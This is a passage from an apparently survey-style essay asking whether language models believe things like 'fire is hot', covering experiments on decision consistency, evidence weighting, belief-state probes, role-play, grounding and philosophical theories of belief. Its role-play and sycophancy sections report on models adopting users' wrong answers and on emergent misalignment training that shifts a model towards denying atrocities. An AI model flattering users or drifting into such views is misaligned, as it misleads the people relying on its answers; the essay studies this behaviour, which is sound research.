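The model answered 16 prompts about each case. In three, it estimated how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these 13 came in matched sets of three. In the first prompt of one set, the rule was to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. In the second, missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, the model could take a bet that would win two points if the patient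 was sick and lose one point otherwise. Anyone who maximises the expected result should give the same answer to all three.

The researchers assumed that each case has one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The probability of a "yes" to decision $j$ depends on $z$ alone:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

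$\alpha_j$ helps set the value of $z$ at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch between them sharper. Because $\beta_j$ must be positive, a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour, so a good fit would mean little.

Suppose a model has a 0.3 degree of belief that a patient is sick. The table shows how often it would recommend screening if its tipping points matched its instructions.

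| Instructed threshold | Sharp switch ($\beta = 5$) | Gradual switch ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 63% |
| 33.3% | 32% | 46% |

The researchers fitted these curves to some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable ones, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and the results improved broadly in line with general ability.

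For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even for a domain or decision framing that the researchers had not used to fit the curves. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. A single stated probability was a good measure of $z$, and in the best models it alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance.

Weaker models were less consistent across wordings. They often needed a higher degree of belief to say "yes" when the prompt described the decision as a bet, although the payoffs were equivalent. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder argue that even in the weaker models, the answers to all three framings vary with one underlying number. These models may have a degree of belief but fail to convert it into the decision the instructions require.

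The results count against the view that a capable model's answers depend too much on wording for any belief to explain them. They are weaker evidence about what goes on inside the model, because a simple formula that calculates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would pass the same test, and few people would say it believes anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs, though some philosophers hold that having a belief is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

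The models were also prompted to reason before answering, which may have made their answers more consistent. The test needs cases in which a model's credence varies, so it would be hard to run on "fire is hot", where the credence should be close to 1 every time.

### How firmly a model holds an answer

A degree of belief does not show how much evidence it would take to change it. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses of a coin, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If they began with no idea of the coin's bias, each should predict heads with probability

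$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

where $k$ is the number of heads and $n$ the number of tosses. Both get 0.5. After one more head, the first observer should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth. The study tested whether nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, give a belief the weight its evidence deserves. Some prompts listed 64 coin tosses in order, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so an ideal observer would treat them alike.

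In six of the models, the researchers compared records and summaries that led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far. The two estimates moved equally far only in Qwen3-32B, and only for one of the two questions the researchers used.

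To express weight as a number of tosses, they compared how strongly the old evidence still affected the estimate ($a$) with how strongly $m$ new tosses affected it ($S$):

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

If old evidence has twice the effect of 16 new tosses, it counts as 32 tosses. Across the nine models, 64 old tosses counted as 20 to 53 when given as a record and as 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

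The weight Llama 3.1 8B gave to a source's report also depended on the wording of the question. In one test, a source told the model how likely the coin was to land heads, and the model had to answer two questions about the same quantity. When it had to say how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, 16 new tosses did not change its estimate. When it had to give the probability of heads on the next toss, it treated the source's report as worth 54 tosses.

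Li and colleagues suggest that these models work out the weight of the evidence behind an answer from the text each time, rather than keeping a count of it. Results from written reasoning support this. When three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, they treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether the tosses were given as a summary or as a record. Their answers followed the written counts even when they had miscounted. The problem may also be smaller in leading commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the record's weight. The researchers could not tell how much hidden reasoning contributed to these results.

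Given these findings, a single number $z$ may predict a model's answers at one moment, but predicting how the model will revise them takes at least one more. In small models, even the current answers may not agree with each other. After a record of 64 coin tosses, Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for the next toss largely followed the share of heads, but its stated estimate hardly responded to it.

All these beliefs formed within a prompt. "Fire is hot" is a belief stored during training, with no list of observations in the prompt for the model to reread, so its weight could behave quite differently. Li and colleagues leave such beliefs for later work. The closest evidence so far comes from the challenges to implanted claims, which show whether a model gives up a claim but not how many observations the claim is worth.

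### The technical "belief state"

Statisticians use "belief state" in a narrower sense. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between hidden states and produces visible symbols, and a belief state is the full list of probabilities an observer assigns to those states. Suppose a fire in a closed stove is either burning well or dying. Each minute, it crackles with probability 0.8 if burning well and 0.2 if dying. A listener who starts with 0.5 for each state and hears a crackle should raise the probability of "burning well" to 0.8. If one in ten fires that are burning well starts to die each minute, and dying fires never recover, the probability that this fire will be burning well the next minute is 0.72. The belief state for that minute is 0.72 for "burning well" and 0.28 for "dying".

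A belief state can contain more information than a prediction of the next symbol. For example, two fires may be equally likely to crackle in the next minute, even though one has plenty of wood left and the other will go out soon afterwards.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so these are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered the belief state, accounting for 83% to 99% of its variation at the best layer. Probes trained on shuffled belief states did very badly. For many of the processes, the activations also contained information about the belief state that could not be recovered from next-letter probabilities.

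The researchers then changed the activations at the last ten letters to match a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those the new state implies, while inserting a random belief state had no such effect. But changing the belief state also changes the next-letter probabilities that follow from it, so it is unclear whether the models use the extra information to predict later letters. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well.

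This result is compatible with the finding that models keep no count of their evidence, because the tasks differ. The current state of a stove depends mostly on recent sounds, while the weight of a belief about a coin depends on the total number of tosses. A model could therefore track the stove well and still be bad at keeping count of the tosses. A belief state of this kind concerns the source of the letters in the prompt and disappears with the prompt. The result shows that models can represent uncertainty about something hidden, which is only part of what it takes to believe that fire is hot.

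### Whose belief it is

The same weights can produce a physics lesson, a story about a witch who bathes in cold flames, and polite agreement with a user who thinks fire is cold. On his blog, Wilder asks whether the believer is the trained model, the model with particular instructions, or the model with a whole conversation. If the model's characters contradict each other, the model could be a platform that simulates several believers, or a single believer that plays all of them.

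An experiment by Smolin and Wilder suggests that a model's beliefs depend on both its weights and the conversation. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. But answers given after one piece of reasoning also helped predict decisions made after another, as one would expect if the shared weights give every conversation similar starting beliefs.

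#### Playing a character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They tested false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible substance, the aether. They used a truth probe to measure how far each claim moved towards "true", on a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one. They also had the model assert each claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

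Instructions to play a character changed what the model said but barely affected the probe readings. The effects of training varied widely in depth. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer training on the character's outlook and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training that causes broad misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% |

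The last row describes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something like bad medical advice starts to misbehave in many other ways. Its figures come from different claims than those in the other rows, and the shift is measured on claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators. After the lightest training, the model defended 65% of the true statements that its character would accept and 14% of the false ones. It often took back a false claim while still speaking as the character. The model seems to have been acting while keeping its ordinary beliefs. The heavier forms of training seem to change some of those beliefs.

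Other evidence suggests that a conversation can change a model's internal representations as well as its answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. To stop the probes from detecting only the expected answer, they included examples that instructed the model to give the opposite of every true answer. They then fed the model conversations in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness or comes to describe itself as a god. The probes' readings stayed roughly the same for general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that the probes classified false answers as correct.

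The two studies used different models, characters and probes, so they do not directly contradict each other. The reversed readings could mean that the model comes to treat the character's claims as true, or that the probe still partly detects which answer suits the conversation. The readings changed much less when the text was a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction. The witch's story would therefore probably have little effect on a model's reading for "fire is hot", but a long conversation in which the model plays someone who denies that fire burns might change it substantially.

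#### Agreeing with the user

A model that agrees with a user's mistake may be trying to please the user, or the user's claim may have changed which answer the model takes to be correct. To test this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that four leading models had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim.

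The models often adopted the wrong answer whoever the source was, and an expert or a reference work influenced them more than the user did. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The results changed little when only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. These results fit better with models giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence than with models merely hiding their real view.

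Activations also suggest that the change is gradual. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning to predict how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's wrong one. The predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in this preference in a model with 8 billion weights and 48% in the smallest model tested.

A model that holds beliefs well should resist a bare denial but change its answer when given good evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured both tendencies, using suggested answers that were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was much steadier, but it hardly distinguished between a user's opinion and a reliable source. Sonnet 5 distinguished between them more,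 but it accepted most unsupported claims.

Telling models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In open models, researchers found a tiny set of weights that supported agreement with users. Setting these weights to zero reduced the agreement and left most other abilities intact, but it also weakened the response to reliable corrections. The two behaviours therefore seem to share some weights. A model that never gives in to a user who calls fire cold might also ignore a thermometer reading from a flame that is actually cold.

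## Whether "hot" in a text-trained model refers to heat

A language model trained only on text has had no sensory contact with fire. Its state for "hot" might have all the right connections to "burn", "oven" and "thermometer" and still not be about heat. In that case, the state could not be part of a belief that fire is hot.

Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Does the model represent the structure of temperature, for example that boiling water is hotter than a bath and a bath is hotter than ice?
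- Does "hot" refer to heat when the model uses it?
- Does the model know what heat feels like?

A text can have some of the structure of temperature, and its words can refer to temperatures, without containing any knowledge of what heat feels like. A printed table of melting points is one example.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols can be about anything if only other symbols define them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites his comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "hot" leads to the entries for "temperature" and "fire", which lead only to more entries and never to heat itself. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations from the bottom up.

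Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns from patterns in the signals to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus has no useful advice because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

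The story combines a prediction with a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up poorly, since chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears and burns. They train on vastly more text than two islanders could exchange, including a lot about emergencies. But their good advice doesn't refute the claim about meaning. An octopus that had intercepted enough first-aid manuals could tell an islander to hold a burn under cool water, even if it had encountered burns only through signals.

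Xie and Alanwar also cite a mathematical result by Merrill and colleagues about learning meaning from people's statements. If expressions keep the same value in every context, a learner can emulate their meaning. But if the value changes with context, as it does for "hot" in "hot bath" and "hot star", there may be no program that can.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

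1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.

If both are true, a chatbot's sentence "Fire is hot" is neither true nor false.

The case for the premise about intentions begins with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though her listeners would naturally choose the interpretation that makes it true. Her intention therefore seems to help determine what "bat" means. "Hot" can work the same way. A guest who calls a stew hot because she thinks it has just come off the stove says something false if the stew is cold, even if it is full of chilli.

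The argument then extends to all words, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. "Boot" is footwear in Canada but can also be part of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. This intention need not be conscious, and she only needs to have a concept that explains her choice of word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why models lack even these modest intentions. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the club. A transformer can process proteins or brain scans as well as text, so nothing indicates to it that its input is language. It is trained only to predict tokens.

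The point about "bat" holds only for the initial word vector. Attention then uses context to separate the two meanings, and the difference affects what the model writes next. This resembles having two concepts that explain two uses of a word. One can still doubt that either set of activations is about animals or clubs, which is the grounding problem again.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill try to avoid that problem by locating meaning in the relations among a system's internal states. On this view, a model could mean heat by "hot" if it used the word in the right inferences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same structure can fit many subjects. A circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure as the word "and", but it may be part of an electrical panel that represents nothing. Similarly, an ordered scale from ice to fire could stand for prices or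 loudness. Links to burning and boiling would rule out these simple alternatives, but relations alone cannot rule out every other set of things related in the same way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why meaningless outputs are so useful. They suggest that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote them, as someone might read a sentence into the trail of an ant crawling across sand. But the ant's trail resembles a sentence only by accident, while a model writes that fire is hot because people have written that it is.

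### Reference inherited from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that this history is enough for reference. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got his name from a community that uses it for him. In the same way, a model's "hot" would refer to heat because the people who wrote its training text used "hot" for heat.

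Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy inherits the reference only because she intends to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon", gives it to a pet aardvark, and so no longer uses it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention is little more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear reason why a model could not have it.

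Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe how text can inherit meaning without any intention. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him even if the machine made it by accident. New sentences are harder to account for, because a program that copied single words at random would produce a sensible sentence only by luck. But language models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence lets even new sentences derive their meaning from the training text.

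Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer by imagining a language with English grammar but completely different meanings. If its speakers had produced the same texts, training would have produced the same weights, so the weights do not depend on what the texts mean. This is a good argument that nothing inside the model fixes the reference of "hot". But anyone who thinks that reference depends on history can accept that, since two identical photocopies can refer to different people if their originals did.

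Inherited reference is therefore a strong reply to the claim that a model's outputs are meaningless, but it does not show that the model believes fire is hot. A photocopy of the sentence "Fire is hot" also refers to heat, but the photocopier doesn't believe the sentence, because that belief requires an internal state about heat.

### A state selected for tracking heat

In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued that a model's vectors can be about the world even if the model has no body. They call the question of how this is possible the vector grounding problem. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. For instance, natural selection could give a nerve cell the function of detecting heat if animals with such cells avoided burns and left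 more offspring. The cell would then be in error if it responded to ice.

A text-trained model can meet the condition about information indirectly. People call fires hot because fires are hot, so an internal state that tracks their use of the word also carries information about heat. Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training from human feedback to meet the condition about selection. If raters reward advice about burns because it is correct, training may preserve an internal state because it helps the model get burns right. A wrong answer would then be a mistake about burns, not just an unlikely string of words.

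Lederman and Mahowald object that models without such feedback also produce text that seems meaningful. This objection is weaker against an account of internal states, since the text could inherit its meaning in the way Lederman and Mahowald themselves describe. A more serious worry is that training may select for something other than tracking heat. Next-word training rewards predicting what people write, and feedback rewards what raters accept. A state that survives for either reason may have the function of tracking people's words or opinions, much as a truth probe may detect what people would say. The case that such a state tracks heat would be stronger if the raters checked answers against thermometers.

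It is also hard to find out why training preserved a state. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) separates this question from whether the state contributes to success now, which researchers can test by switching it off. Quigley and Maynard examined an agent in a simple simulated world and a set of pretrained word vectors. In both, they found evidence that a mechanism contributed to performance, but could not certify that training had kept it for that reason. So even if altering a model's activations for "hot" changes its advice about burns, this does not prove the activations have the function of tracking heat.

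### Names that nobody has used before

A model seems unable to inherit a name's reference from its training text when it invents the name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed when the Reign of Terror ended. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably no training text uses it for him.

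Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the name its reference:

- Raters might supply it through their feedback, but models without feedback could probably do the task too.
- Builders can give a device this ability. A precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But the same language model would seem just as able to refer if its builders had only wanted it to measure the probability of sentences.
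- The person who wrote the prompt might have intended the new name to refer to someone, but a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers may interpret the name as Robespierre's. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it has to explain why the same words would mean nothing if the wind had blown them into sand.

They think it is simpler to say that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. They count this as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to the view that a system has such states if those states explain its behaviour well.

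But the example does not show how a model's words first came to refer. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre through older expressions such as "French Revolution" and "executed". Similarly, if a model coined "flarn" for anything too hot to touch and applied it correctly to stoves and embers, "flarn" would refer to hot things only if "hot" already did. The new word would show that the model can extend its vocabulary to suit a purpose, which a photocopier cannot do.

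### How much text reveals about the senses

Whether or not "hot" refers to heat in a text-trained model, text contains much of the structure of perception. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the geometry of colour words in language models matches how people perceive the colours. Co-occurrence in text can produce such a geometry, as it does for the months, which models arrange in a circle.

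Other studies test whether word vectors predict how strongly people connect words with each sense. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, had Mandarin speakers rate words from 0 to 5 on six senses and five kinds of bodily action. They then fitted a simple formula to predict the ratings from word vectors and tested it on words left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. People rated "breakfast" 2.70 for touch, and the formula predicted 1.55.

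In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) similarly predicted ratings for about 34,000 English words and phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model had a mean squared error of about 0.016, compared with 0.028 for guessing the average rating every time. It improved the predictions for all eleven dimensions, including touch. But when students chose which invented words suggested touch, their choices did not correlate significantly with the model's predictions.

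Taste and smell had the smallest errors in the English study but the lowest correlations in the Chinese one. Much of this contrast probably comes from the use of different measures. Most of the Chinese words had taste and smell ratings below 1, and a formula that always predicts a low number for these words makes small errors but orders them badly.

These ratings also contain little information about temperature. "Fire" and "ice" could both get high scores for touch, so predicting the scores perfectly would not show which of them is hot.

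#### Asking a model to see or hear

The wording of a prompt can bring out more of this sensory structure. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave picture captions to a text-only model and asked it to imagine seeing what they described. They checked whether captions the model represented similarly belonged to pictures that a vision model represented similarly. Asking the model to imagine seeing increased this match, and asking it to imagine hearing increased the match with an audio model's representations of sounds.

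The effect appeared only after the model had continued the caption. Removing sensory words from the continuation reduced the match. Adding random visual words to captions also reduced it, so the details had to suit the scene. When a model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, the request to see also raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. The experiments did not include touch.

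#### Where models fall short

Qihui Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that text-only models' ratings of words match human ratings less well for sensory and motor properties than for others. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found that the match also depends on how researchers ask. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When the models rated nouns on 14 dimensions, including touch, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people.

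The models did much worse when they listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensation, emotion and word association, then compared how often people and models used each category for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while agreement between people was above 0.9. The models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. They seem to have some of the sensory and emotional information but not to use it spontaneously as people do. This test used abstract words, so it does not show that models would do equally badly on "fire".

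### Pictures and thermometers

Many current models also train on images. A photograph of a fire depends on the fire itself, not only on what somebody wrote about it, so image training gives a model another connection to the world. The connection to heat is still indirect, because an ordinary camera records a fire's glow, not its temperature.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested whether image training improves sensory knowledge. They wrote 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. The touch questions covered temperature, weight, hardness and other properties. Across four pairs of related models, the model trained on images scored on average only 2.32 percentage points higher than the text-only one. BERT, an older text-only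 model, did best on a separate test of whether a sensory word's vector is closer to that of its synonym than to that of its opposite.

| | Questions about sight | Questions about other senses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2-72B, text only | 52.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, text and images | 54.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 91.6% |

The models did worst on questions about how shapes, symbols and bodies look after they turn, fold or move. On the other senses, the better models did about as well as people. On touch questions, people answered 88% correctly, while the small model GPT-4o mini answered 80% of a held-out set correctly, and 95% after training on other questions from the test. Newer models may do better on the visual questions, but these results already make it doubtful that a model needs to touch things to answer ordinary questions about how they feel.

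Tools can connect a model to heat more directly than pictures can. If a model can read a thermometer, a hot stove can change its activations without anyone describing the stove. The reading may still arrive as a number in text, but it depends on that particular stove's temperature and can correct the model's earlier guess. This strengthens the case that the model's state is about heat, especially if training rewards the model for getting such temperatures right, though it does not make the model feel warmth.

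### Believing without feeling

People who have been blind from birth show how much a person can know about a sensation she has never had. According to Xie and Alanwar, blind people's knowledge of how animals look mostly matches that of sighted people, except for colour. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, in which blind participants had much more trouble than sighted ones grouping and sorting animals by colour. This is compatible with the finding that text contains the geometry of colours, since someone can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing which animals are orange.

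A blind person can believe that fire engines are red. Her word "red" refers to the same colour as everyone else's, and her belief would be false if fire engines were green. So a person can have beliefs about a sensory property without knowing what it is like to sense it. Similarly, someone born without any sense of temperature could learn from thermometers, burns and other people that fire is hot.

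The comparison is limited because a blind person can touch, hear and move about, and shares an environment with the people who teach her the word. Her case shows that a believer can lack one sense, but it doesn't show that a system can lack all of them. A text-trained model depends much more than she does on inherited reference and on what its training selected for.

The question about reference matters most of the three for belief. The belief that fire is hot is true or false depending on the temperature of fire, so the model's internal state must be about heat to count as that belief. The state must also capture some of the structure of temperature, or the model could not conclude that a pan over a flame will get hotter. The belief doesn't require knowing what heat feels like, and even a theory that reserves belief for conscious beings need not require them to have felt heat.

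## Which theories of belief count a language model as a believer

Suppose that "hot" in a language model does refer to heat. Whether the model believes that fire is hot still depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. It also depends on which system one means by "the model":

- A bare model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token.
- A chatbot is a program that runs a bare model repeatedly to write replies, and takes turns with a user.
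- An agent is a chatbot that can also carry out tasks in many steps, for example by searching the web, running code or moving a robot's arm.

### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that someone who believes that fire is hot has an internal state that means that fire is hot and has the effects a belief should have. Jerry Fodor's version, which *AI Wellbeing* applies to AI systems, requires that such states be true or false, that they cause things, and that common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that someone who wants to boil water and believes that fire is hot will usually put the pot over the fire.

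A state must represent something to be a belief. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behaviour robust to small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

"Information" here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

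$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose half of the objects a model reads about are hot. The uncertainty about whether an object is hot is then 1 bit. If an internal state is active for 90% of the hot objects and 10% of the others, knowing whether the state is active leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the state carries 0.53 bits of information about whether an object is hot.

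Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, because nearly everything carries some information about everything else. A street map carries information about the streets, but also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who finds her way with the map uses only the information about the streets, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets and not the ink.

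Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions that philosophers have set for representation. Their central example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the network did equally well on games with an opening left out of its training.

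Later work suggested that Othello-GPT chooses moves partly by applying thousands of narrow rules. Those rules still use the model's representation of the board, so the finding doesn't undermine the case that it has one. The case that the model reasons with this representation is weaker, because Fodor's third condition requires the state to work as beliefs do in ordinary thinking.

Evidence from larger models is more relevant to "fire is hot". In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate components handled the final wording in each language. If "fire" and "hot" work this way, the model's representation does not depend on one English sentence.

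Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs require. A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does, and they consider this potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. They suggest two replies:

- Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, such as one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write a good poem.
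- One stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs. The model would then sometimes say things it does not believe.

The idea of separate agents does little to weaken the case that a language model believes fire is hot, because all the agents would probably share that belief. The idea of a single goal fits less well with the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, in which models adopted a user's mistake about as often when the user would not see the answer as when the user would.

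Grace Helton's account of belief raises a problem for the view that language models have stored beliefs. She argues that people ought to revise any belief in response to strong counter-evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. She concludes that a state that cannot change in response to evidence is not a belief. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so evidence from a user cannot change what the weights store. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation, so evidence can change their active representations. On Helton's account, a model could then have an active belief that fire is hot without a stored one. Good evidence of a cold flame might change the model's active representations in one conversation but have no effect on the next.

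### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists hold that to believe that fire is hot is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways, such as calling it hot, keeping one's hands out of it and being surprised by a cold flame. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, calls such views superficialist because they make belief depend only on facts near the surface. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Some brain structure makes an extravert outgoing, but a being with a completely different brain and the same pattern of behaviour, thought and feeling would be just as extraverted.

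Schwitzgebel defends this view by appealing to why people care about belief. Suppose Trina believes something and Jordan has exactly the same dispositions but a different inner structure, so philosophers say he only "schmelieves" it. Everyone else would still want a word for what Trina and Jordan share, because it helps them predict what a friend will do, think and feel. Schwitzgebel concludes that these shared dispositions are what "belief" meant, or should have meant, all along.

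Critics such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reply that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying mechanisms. But an account that includes too much detail about human mechanisms can exclude other believers. For example, people often feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If belief required this discomfort, a being that calmly revised its views would have no beliefs.

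Egan's Martian-controlled robot is a harder case for dispositionalism because it seems to have the right dispositions but no beliefs. A dispositionalist could answer that the dispositions belong to the Martians and the robot together. The example does not count against language models having beliefs, because nobody outside a model chooses its words.

#### Belief without the experience

Dispositionalists disagree about whether belief involves conscious experience. "Narrow" versions of the theory count only behaviour and links to other mental states as part of belief. Schwitzgebel also counts experiences such as surprise and inner speech, partly because people who ask what a friend believes want to know what she privately thinks. On his view, a system that behaved like a believer but had no experiences would be at best an in-between case of belief. *AI Wellbeing* objects that people could plausibly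 know that advanced aliens visiting Earth had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

To avoid waiting for an answer about consciousness, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief\*", which requires only the behaviour and the links between states that one can define through behaviour. A language model would believe\* that fire is hot if it met conditions like these:

- It consistently says so, in one wording or another, when someone asks.
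- It often brings the fact in when another question depends on it, such as whether a pan will burn someone.
- It rarely denies the fact, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know.
- It combines the fact with other things it believes\* to reach straightforward conclusions.
- It keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless new evidence appears.

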